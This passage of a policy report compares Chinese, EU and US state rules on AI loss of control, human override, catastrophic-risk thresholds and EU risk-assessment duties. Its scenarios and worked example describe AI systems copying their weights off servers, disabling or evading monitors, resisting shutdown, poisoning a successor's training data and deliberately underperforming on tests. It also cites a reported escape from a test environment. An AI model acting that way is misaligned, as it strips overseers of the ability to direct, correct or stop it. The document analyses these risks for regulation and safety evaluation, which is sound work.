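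The December 2025 draft included a "manual take-over" rule, under which a human employee would have had to replace the AI when a user was in serious danger, for instance when a conversation turned to suicide. The final Article 13 requires only "necessary intervention measures", including assisting the user and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI had expected the agencies to remove requirements that industry would struggle to carry out at scale. The final text also exempts productivity assistants and tutoring bots, so it generally won't cover an agent that books travel or writes code.

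The takeover requirement was meant to protect a distressed person, and a provider could have met it with a model that was fully under control. It would have done little about a model that resists shutdown. Still, it specifically required providers to put a human in charge at a critical moment, and drafters removed it. Providers that neglect the softer duty can face penalties, because regulators can attach penalties to a departmental rule.

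### Why the agent opinions do not bind companies

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency) and MIIT issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The Opinions are policy guidance, although some accounts treat them as binding from 15 July.

The July 2026 effective date is that of the human-like AI measures, and the opinions have no effective date. Commentators often discuss the two texts together, and Zhao groups them with the ethics measures as three regulatory developments that made July 2026 a milestone, which could easily give the impression that all three took effect that month.

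"Opinions" of this kind are normative documents, which cannot create fines under the Administrative Penalty Law. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the government republished on its website, calls these Opinions "implementation guidelines". In China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui of Shihui Partners describes them as a supporting document for the State Council's "AI+" initiative, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027.

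The wording also suggests that the framework does not itself regulate agents. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, most of the 38 items begin with verbs such as "develop", "explore", "encourage" and "support". Where the word "shall" appears, it usually applies to the authorities, as when regulators "shall determine permissible application scenarios" in sensitive sectors. Item 5 calls for faster research into policies, regulations and ethical standards for agents, and no clause sets out a penalty.

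The opinions can still change what companies do. Wang sees them as aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, which now have guidance for pilots, testing, rollout and building infrastructure. A state-owned bank will probably not buy an agent that ignores the opinions, which gives its suppliers a reason to follow them. Officials can also make individual items binding later.

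### Final authority and the blocking of bad behaviour

The Cyberspace Administration of China presented the opinions partly as a response to loss of control. In its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official lists "behavioral loss-of-control", privacy leaks and unauthorised actions among the risks that come from agents' autonomy and extensive permissions.

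The main answer is in item 6, which sorts an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make by itself. The user must be able to know about the agent's autonomous actions and keep the final decision over them, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation. A shopping agent, for instance, could compare prices by itself but need approval to pay, while only the user could decide to take out a loan. The opinions do not assign any particular decision to a group, so whoever writes the later standards will have to do so.

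Other items deal with an agent that goes wrong anyway. Item 2 calls for tools to discover, intervene in, block and recover from behaviour that breaks the rules. Suppose an office agent that may read files starts deleting them:

1. A monitor compares its actions with its permissions and flags the deletions.
2. The system pauses the agent and alerts an employee.
3. The system withdraws the agent's access, so that it cannot carry on by another route.
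4. The employee restores the files from a backup.

Item 7 adds built-in behavioural rules and traceable records, perhaps using blockchain, so that investigators can reconstruct what the agent did. Item 10 calls for early warnings and for joint review by people and machines. Under Item 11, agents in sensitive sectors and key industries would be subject to filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the item relies mainly on companies assessing themselves and on platforms managing the agents they host.

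These measures suit an agent that makes mistakes or that an attacker has hijacked. They are weaker against an agent that hides its actions from the monitor, because every later step depends on monitoring. Giving the user final authority also assumes that there is a user, but an agent still in training has only its developer. The opinions give developers no comparable rule about who may stop an experiment, although they name safety as a principle for the whole life cycle, including research.

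Geopolitechs attributes this approach partly to disagreement about the danger. Many Chinese experts think that accounts of agents running out of control assume unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that, in practice, people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down. Those limits are useful and give good reason to doubt the simplest takeover stories. But the argument assumes that the limits work, and version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published four months after the opinions, gives examples of limits that failed.

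### Standards, and how one can become compulsory

In China, technical standards often supply the detail that policy documents leave out. TC260's practice guidelines on AI emergency response, published in September 2025, cover harmful content, data security failures and cyberattacks. Companies grade each incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The highest level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the second-highest includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data.

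The guidelines also recommend that a company form a response team, run drills and monitor the model's inputs and outputs. When something goes wrong, the company should contain the damage, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators of significant incidents. AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines omit loss of control. If an agent escaped a test environment and attacked another company, the incident might count as a cyberattack, but most of the examples in that category, such as model tampering, are attacks on the AI. TC260 cannot fine a company that ignores the guidelines, though other rules may require it to report incidents.

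More specific standards for agents are on the way. The 90-page TC260 study of agents identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards, six of them as priorities for the next one to two years. The list begins with a general security framework and also covers testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents and the classification of applications by risk. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety, which Concordia AI has joined. In May 2026, according to a list of new rules by Han Kun Law Offices (2026), TC260 issued guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, and the national standards authorities approved eight documents on how agents connect to one another. These documents are technical guidance, the mildest form of national standard.

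Within six months, MIIT had given companies a commercial reason to follow standards on agents. Phones, tablets and wearables need a licence to connect to China's public telecom network. Under a notice MIIT issued on 6 November, the testing for this licence includes standards-based checks that any pre-installed agent must pass. The checks cover the agent's use of permissions, its communications, data security, users' rights and how it carries out tasks, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that agents should also carry a unique identity code modelled on the national interconnection standards. If a device changes significantly, its maker must report the change to MIIT and have the device tested again.

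The notice is only a normative document, but it works through a licensing system that already has legal force. A manufacturer whose phone fails the test cannot lawfully sell it for use on the network, which may cost the manufacturer far more than a fine. The notice covers a frontier model in a data centre only if someone installs an agent based on that model on a device, and even then the test examines the agent and the device together.

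At the World Internet Conference in November, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Douyin, launched a voluntary convention on the development of agents, as Science and Technology Daily reported in *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). Item 13 of the opinions had encouraged this kind of self-regulation.

### The human override, from principle to penalty

The demand that a person be able to overrule an AI system appears in most of these texts, so it is a good test of how far a principle has moved towards law:

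| Text | What it asks for | What follows if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | A human control system at critical stages | Nothing |
| Ethics measures, March 2026 | Reviewers consider whether users can control and intervene in the system | The committee can reject or stop the project; authorities can apply penalties from other laws |
| Human-like AI measures, April 2026 | "Necessary intervention measures" when a user is in danger, in place of the draft's human takeover | Penalties are possible |
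| Agent opinions, May 2026 | Users keep the final decision, and tools block bad behaviour | Nothing under the opinions themselves |
| TC260 study of agents, spring 2026 | Limits on autonomy and ways to intervene | Nothing, unless a later standard becomes compulsory |
| Notice on devices with agents, November 2026 | Checks on permissions and on how agents carry out tasks | The device gets no network licence |

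A penalty first appears in the ethics measures, where it applies more clearly to the review procedure than to the override. The agent opinions came later and describe human authority in more detail, but they have less legal force. Chinese regulators put versions of this demand into several texts, depending on which ministry was writing and what it was regulating, rather than steadily giving it more force.

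A mandatory national standard could close the gap by requiring every agent to have a stop function that the agent cannot alter. The opinions support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but do not specify an override. In July 2026, the CAC published a draft revision of the Internet Information Services Measures, an administrative regulation from 2000, for a second round of comments. Article 10 of the *互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026) would strengthen the link between mandatory national standards and the law by requiring online services to meet them.

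The draft also has a part on AI services and would blacklist serious offenders, according to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). Regulators could restrict blacklisted companies or ban them from providing online services. Most of the draft concerns familiar problems such as fake accounts, online abuse and rumours. The draft would need the State Council's approval and a suitable standard before it could enforce a human override.

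### Liability in the courts

Courts can also give these expectations some force. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published opinions on AI disputes, which it described as the first such document from any country's highest court. The 24 articles cover subjects including deepfakes, invasions of privacy, self-driving cars, AI products and intellectual property. *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (Supreme People's Court, 2026) allows a person harmed through AI to win damages only if the defendant was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise.

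To decide fault, judges weigh how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how great the potential risks were. They also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage. If an agent wiped a customer's records, its developer would probably be in a weaker position if it had left out a stop function that competitors' products had. A lawyer might cite the TC260 framework or the agent opinions to show that the precaution was well known.

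A member of the court's adjudication committee called the document a normative document, People's Court Daily reported in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). It is not a judicial interpretation, the type of text that Chinese courts can cite as a legal basis for a judgment. It also favours open-source developers, who may escape liability if they provide code modules free of charge and have disclosed the modules' functions and safety risks, according to the newspaper's summary, *以人为本智能向善* (2026). The court quoted Xi's call for timely measures against loss of control when it presented the document, but damages can only compensate an identifiable victim after the event, so they are little help against a disaster that destroys the defendant, the court or the claimant.

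### The AI law that China has not yet written

Officials now say a general AI law is coming. According to China Policy, the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on laws for the healthy development of AI, together with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director at the NDRC, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's report, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), gives no date for a draft.

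Scholars have written several drafts of their own. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law produced two of about 30 pages each. Nanjing University followed in April 2026 with a 13-page "basic law". Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector to supply the details. A Zhejiang University proposal appeared in October.

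The Nanjing draft shows how a broad AI law could leave out loss of control. Its list of prohibited uses, as Concordia AI summarises it, covers harm to national security, terrorism, serious violations of dignity, mass discrimination, the manipulation of minors and mass surveillance. These are all things people do with AI. The draft comes closest to covering loss of control in its high-risk category, which includes systems whose capacity for automated decisions or large-scale spread could set off systemic risk. That might include an autonomous model that copies itself, but a regulator would have to argue that it does.

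Whether China should have a single AI law is still disputed. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Wang Xinrui also sees a place for "small-incision" legislation, short laws that each address a typical risk. They might suit loss of control better than a comprehensive code, since a short law could require a tested override for the most capable models before there is agreement on copyright, data and other issues. No official has publicly proposed such a law.

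## Defining the risk: legal wording and thresholds

Legislators who want to regulate loss of control must decide which risks count and which companies the rule covers. The EU and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have settled both questions in different ways, but China's binding rules do not yet settle either. The EU defines the risk by what people can no longer do with a model, while the states define it by how much harm the model might cause in one incident.

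### The European definition

The AI Act binds companies directly, but it defines only the broader category of systemic risk. The definition of loss of control is in an appendix to the Code of Practice, which developers may decline to sign.

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a systemic risk has three features:

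- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and their customers.

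The link to loss of control comes from recital 110. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. They create no duties but help courts interpret the law's articles. Recital 110 lists dangers that international work on AI has identified, including unintended problems controlling models that depart from human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

The Code's drafters turned that list into four "specified" risks that providers must always assess, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The four are loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because "or" joins the verbs, losing any one of these abilities is enough, so a model that engineers can switch off but cannot retrain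 would qualify.

The appendix then lists possible sources of such risks: misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking, and creating or improving other AI without human direction. Self-reasoning includes a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. These are examples, so a provider cannot dismiss a risk just because its cause is not on the list.

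"Reliably" is the hardest word to apply because every current model sometimes ignores an instruction. Read literally, it would mean that a chatbot that keeps giving long answers after a user asks for short ones is out of control. The Act's three features rule out such cases, because a long answer has no significant impact on the EU market. Under the Code, signatories should also resolve doubts about the appendix by considering the probability and severity of harm. The European rules therefore take severity into account, but they set no figure for how severe a risk must be.

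A company that has not signed can argue for a narrower meaning, though Recital 110 would make it difficult to leave out control altogether. Meta declined to sign, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

### The states' "catastrophic risk"

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show that the three state laws word their definitions almost identically. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and the others take effect on 1 January 2027.

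A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
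2. It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

None of the laws defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could anticipate it, and material if it is important enough to matter to a decision. Neither word sets a minimum probability. Two companies could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is material, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

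"Materially contribute" is a fairly easy standard for the regulator to meet, because the developer's work need not be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. New York's bill once set a stricter test. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that earlier wording required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor". Under that test, a company could have answered almost any concern about loss of control by arguing that a takeover was possible but not probable.

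The single-incident requirement excludes harms that add up across separate events. If a model contributes to 40 deaths in each of ten unrelated accidents, no accident reaches the threshold. The laws do not specify whether similar harms caused by thousands of copies of one model on the same day count as one incident or thousands. A court may have to decide, because an escaped model might well run that many copies of itself.

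Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. An agent that stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency would probably meet the threshold. One that set off a stock market crash would not, even if investors lost $2 trillion, unless the crash also destroyed other property or hurt people.

The third kind of conduct adds loss of control to the definition. It overlaps with the second, since a model that breaks into another company's systems may fall under both. It also covers conduct that does not resemble a crime. Suppose a model that manages a chemical plant disables its monitor to meet a production target, and 60 workers die in the leak that follows. Prosecutors might struggle to call this murder or assault, but the model has evaded its user's control.

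Under the laws, evading control counts only as a route to mass casualties or huge losses. Barrett and colleagues describe a minority view that losing control of an AI system is a harm in itself. The more common view, which the three legislatures adopted, is that it is a dangerous condition that may lead to harm.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further:

- information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the laws' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model);
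- lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute.

The exclusion for public information mainly concerns weapons. The exclusion for federal activity could affect loss of control, because the armed forces and intelligence agencies use frontier models. If a model escaped during a lawful military operation, its developer could argue that the risk fell outside state law. The exclusion for other software should rarely apply to agents because, although they always work through other programs, they usually contribute materially to what those programs do.

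Most of these limits were added late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill (2025) lists the exclusions for public information, share values and federal activity among the changes made to address opposition. The same round of amendments merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk. As a result, a model's ability to evade control has no category of its own in California law and matters only in connection with a large disaster.

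### Three test cases

An agent could copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a rented server without harming anybody, for example if the copy sits idle for a week before engineers find and delete it. The European Code lists self-replication as a source of loss of control, and the Act covers reasonably foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. A signatory to the Code therefore has to consider this possibility before any model has done harm.

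Under state law, the copying is not itself a catastrophe, but the laws define a *risk*, so nobody has to have died. A catastrophic risk exists if the episode shows a foreseeable and material chance that the model will escape again and contribute to more than 50 deaths, but not if the developer can show that the copy had no means of doing serious damage. The same event could therefore count for a model with strong hacking skills and not for a weaker one. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent disasters, but it leaves the judgement largely to the developer, which has a reason to find the copy harmless.

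**People gradually come to depend on AI.** Suppose that over ten years, hospitals, banks and ministries hand more decisions to AI models. Staff lose the skills to check them, and eventually nobody can overrule the models without shutting down essential services. State law almost certainly does not cover this, because there is no single incident and the models have not evaded anyone's control, since people gave it up. Barrett and colleagues describe a version in which small weaknesses build up until some trigger leads to a sudden loss of control. That final event might count as an incident under state law, but a developer would have had no duty to consider the years of growing dependence that made it possible.

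The European definition fits somewhat better. It is based on humans losing an ability, whoever is to blame, and does not require an incident. The Code also treats the level of human oversight and the number of users as possible sources of systemic risk. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and organisations can become dependent on mediocre ones. Each provider also assesses its own models, so if the dependence comes from many companies' products together, a provider could reasonably conclude that its own model did not create the problem.

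The state laws set a threshold of 50 deaths and no higher tier, so human extinction falls into the same legal class as an accident that kills 51 people. Developers may set several thresholds of their own and treat extinction separately, but the laws do not require them to.

With a single class of risk, legislators who disagreed about whether AI could end humanity could still agree that an AI accident that killed 51 people would be unacceptable, and a rule written for that accident also covers larger ones. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one limited to human extinction, because a regulator can investigate a smaller disaster.

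The drawback is that the laws do not specify whether to judge a "material" risk by probability alone or by probability multiplied by severity. A one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, while a 1% risk of killing 51 people amounts to about half a death. A developer that considered only probability might plan for the smaller accident and ignore extinction, whereas one that multiplied probability by severity would do the opposite.

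The EU's approach leaves more room to consider severity. The Code calls for scrutiny proportionate to the risk, and lists irreversible harm among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. But neither the Act's definition of systemic risk nor the Code's definition of loss of control mentions human survival. China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework is more explicit about extinction than either definition.

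### Which models and companies fall under the rules

Both systems identify the models that matter by the amount of computation used to train them, but they set different thresholds and attach different conditions.

| | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Effect of crossing the line | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk | The model is a frontier model |
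| Revenue | No test | More than $500 million a year for the heaviest duties |
| Individual exceptions | The AI Office can exempt a model above the line or include one below it | No power to add or remove individual models |

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has discretion to depart from the European figure, whereas the state figure is fixed. Unlike California, New York limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

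The revenue test applies to the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies. A developer that crosses 10²⁶ FLOP but earns less still has some duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model. California's bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the legislature raised it to $500 million. New York first planned to use training costs instead, covering models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

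Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford compliance, but not of how dangerous its models are. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing for two years. It would avoid the heaviest duties while building the model.

The laws also differ on models that never reach the public. Under the state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intended to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and storing a model as well as releasing it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. METR describes the European duties as covering models that a company has deployed or will deploy in the EU. A laboratory that permanently kept a powerful model for its own research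 might therefore have duties in California but not in Europe.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. These figures are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The rule of thumb introduced earlier gives:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This amount of training compute is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36% of California's. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk. California law doesn't class it as a frontier model, so it places no obligations on the company for this model, whatever the company's revenue.

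The state laws count the computation for the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. If the company used 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning after the original run, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁶, just over the state threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and engineers count only those when estimating computation. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 400 billion for each token would therefore get the same estimate as the model in this example.

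The largest models are now well past both thresholds. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the frontier training runs of 2026 at roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 30 times the EU's threshold and three times the states'. It estimates that frontier training computation has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2012. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds, in less than two years.

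### The case for counting computation

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends training computation as an indirect but objective measure of risk that lets governments act early. A capability test can classify a model only once it exists, and by then a model that evades control may already be a problem. A model that recognises the test may also hide what it can do.

A threshold also spares smaller developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists this as a key advantage and describes 10²⁶ FLOP as an emerging standard, which is meant to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. California's legislature similarly wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening companies behind the frontier, though it acknowledged that smaller companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

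### The objections

One complaint about a fixed threshold is that it soon covers too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic risk duties. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might soon cover hundreds of models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically.

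Other critics worry that a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so next year a model below the threshold may be able to do what today requires a model above it. This would be a reason to lower the threshold.

The two complaints assume different purposes for the threshold. If frontier models are dangerous because nobody knows what they can do, the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. If the danger comes from particular abilities, such as self-copying or disabling a monitor, a model that has them does not become safer when a competitor builds a better one. The AI Act leans towards the first idea, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. For loss of control, the second seems stronger, since an escaped model could do damage without being the best. However,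 defenders would probably be using better models by then, which gives the first idea some support.

A further weakness is that the thresholds count only the computation used in training. Many models now improve their answers by using more computation when they respond (inference). *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses how a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. The second model would be below both thresholds.

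*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a rough correction, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference computation. With equal weights, a model with a hundredth of the training computation could reach the same score by using a hundred times as much inference. This is hard to write into law because the amount of inference depends on the user. The same model could fall below the threshold when it drafts an email and above it when a customer lets it work on a problem for a week, so the developer could no longer tell in advance whether the law applied.

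The figures are also hard to verify. Regulators rely on what companies report about their own computation, and companies do not necessarily track the exact amount. A 10% error would not change the status of a model at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could for a model close to the threshold.

These objections show that computation is a poor measure of danger, but they are less serious when it is used to trigger closer examination and someone can correct the mistakes. The EU can correct them more easily than California, because the AI Office can reclassify individual models and the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. An earlier version of California's bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but the legislature removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting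 by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them.

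## The duty to assess and reduce the risk: the European Union

A company whose model falls into the EU's systemic risk category must look for ways the model could cause large-scale harm, including through loss of control, and must reduce the risk. This duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act and has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission has not fined anyone so far, but it is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke out of their test environments.

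### What Article 55 requires

The article, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, gives providers of these models four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
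3. Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty matters most for loss of control, although the article does not use that phrase. It also does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain, so a company that ran a single test could say it had assessed the risk. The Code of Practice supplies the missing detail.

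### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has every duty in the Act. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

The Code states that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. Signing therefore gives a company less protection than following a European harmonised standard, which carries a formal presumption of compliance. Signatories mainly gain predictability, because they know what the AI Office will look for. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

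Most of the leading Western developers signed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them, and Microsoft also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. Its objections don't affect the commitments relevant to loss of control, which are all in the chapter it signed.

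Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published that August. If any of these companies offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has to show in its own way that it complies with Article 55.

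### The framework and the scenarios

A hypothetical company is training a model called Tern to write and run software with little supervision. The training will take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU threshold, so the company notifies the Commission. It has signed the Code, so it must address loss of control and the three other risks that every signatory assesses.

It starts by writing a safety framework. The chapter, as the European Commission published it, requires this document to be "state-of-the-art" and to cover:

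- the levels of risk, or tiers, that the company will use, and its reasons for choosing them;
- the safeguards that each tier calls for;
- an estimate of when the company will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to proceed;
- who in the company is responsible for what.

The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies on 1 March and plans to release Tern on 1 June, the deadline is 29 March. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The company must reassess the framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if something casts doubt on it, such as a near miss with a similar model at another company.

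The framework must also name trigger points, when the company will run quick checks on the model. These are especially important for loss of control because the Code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market and after certain later changes, and a model could escape long before it goes on the market. The company might decide to check Tern each time the computation used to train it doubles, and again before Tern first gets access to the internet. If the company chose only calendar dates, it could connect Tern to the internet between two checks and still follow its framework.

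Next, the company identifies the risks. Loss of control is on the list automatically, so the company's main task is to write scenarios describing how it might happen. It writes two for Tern. In one, a customer cancels a long task, and Tern copies itself to a rented server to finish it. In the other, the company's engineers use Tern to help train its successor, and Tern alters the training data so that the successor will resist correction.

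The Code lets the company choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as they are "appropriate". A company may therefore be tempted to write only scenarios that existing tests can rule out. The second scenario is much harder to test than the first, because the damage would appear in a model that does not exist yet.

### The tests

The company begins its analysis with information that does not depend on Tern, such as research papers, forecasts and databases of past incidents. In late 2026 this search would turn up the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so the company would struggle to argue that an escape from a test environment is far-fetched.

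Then it tests the model. In one evaluation, Tern works on a long programming task in an isolated environment, and halfway through, researchers tell it to stop. They have left the shutdown script where Tern could edit it. They repeat this 300 times, and Tern stops every time.

The result is less reassuring than it looks. If something happens in none of *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*:

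3 ÷ 300 = 0.01, or 1%

If customers interrupted Tern 100,000 times a day, a refusal rate just under 1% would mean almost 1,000 refusals to stop each day, and the test could easily have missed a rate that high. To lower the limit to one in a million, the researchers would need about three million runs without a refusal.

The calculation also assumes that Tern behaves the same way in tests as at work. Since models often recognise tests, an appendix to the Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified.

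The company uses the scenarios and test results to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, a score or a description. For loss of control it will often be a description, because there is no record of past disasters from which to calculate a rate.

After release, the company has to keep watching how Tern behaves in use, which may reveal failures too rare to appear in 300 runs.

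### The tiers and the decision

The company must decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises this measure as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk and an explanation of how they guide the decision. For loss of control, the risk tiers must be based on what the model can do, though the company may add other measures, such as how often the model tries to do it. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

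The Code contains no ready-made tiers. The company might choose these:

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works alone for hours, but never gets past an ordinary monitor | Logs and a tested stop command |
| 2 | Sometimes gets past an ordinary monitor, or copies itself when it finds a password | A second monitor, isolated environments and gradual release |
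| 3 | Gets past the company's best monitors and can pay for its own computing power | No release and no internal use outside sealed tests |

Outside evaluators instruct Tern to hide a forbidden action from an ordinary monitor, and it succeeds in 4 of 100 attempts, which puts it in tier 2. It fails every test for tier 3, but the Code requires a safety margin to allow for abilities that the tests missed and for safeguards that may not last. The company therefore cannot treat a model that only just fails the tier 3 tests as safely in tier 2.

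Tern must now decide whether to continue. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes a "go/no-go" decision that covers a model's development and use as well as its release. At this point Tern has only an ordinary monitor, so the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria, and it may not proceed until it has reduced that risk.

### The safeguards and the report

The Code separates safety measures, which affect how the model behaves and who can use it, from security measures, which protect the model itself. For safety, the company trains Tern to accept interruptions, adds a second monitor that Tern cannot alter, and gives 50 customers access before releasing the model to everyone. For security, it encrypts Tern's weights and limits how much data can leave the servers. Companies usually take such steps against thieves, but the Code's security goals also cover a model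 that tries to copy itself off the servers or sabotage the company's work.

Then the company assesses the risk again. The two monitors together catch all 100 of Tern's attempts, and the company judges the remaining risk acceptable.

Retesting until a model passes has a weakness. Suppose a test fails to notice a dangerous tendency 10% of the time. A company makes five changes that do nothing and retests after each one. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one pass is:

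1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The model would have a 41% chance of passing without becoming any safer. If the changes taught the model to recognise the test, it would pass every time. Passing after a failure should therefore count for little unless the company can explain why its changes worked or uses a test that is new to the model.

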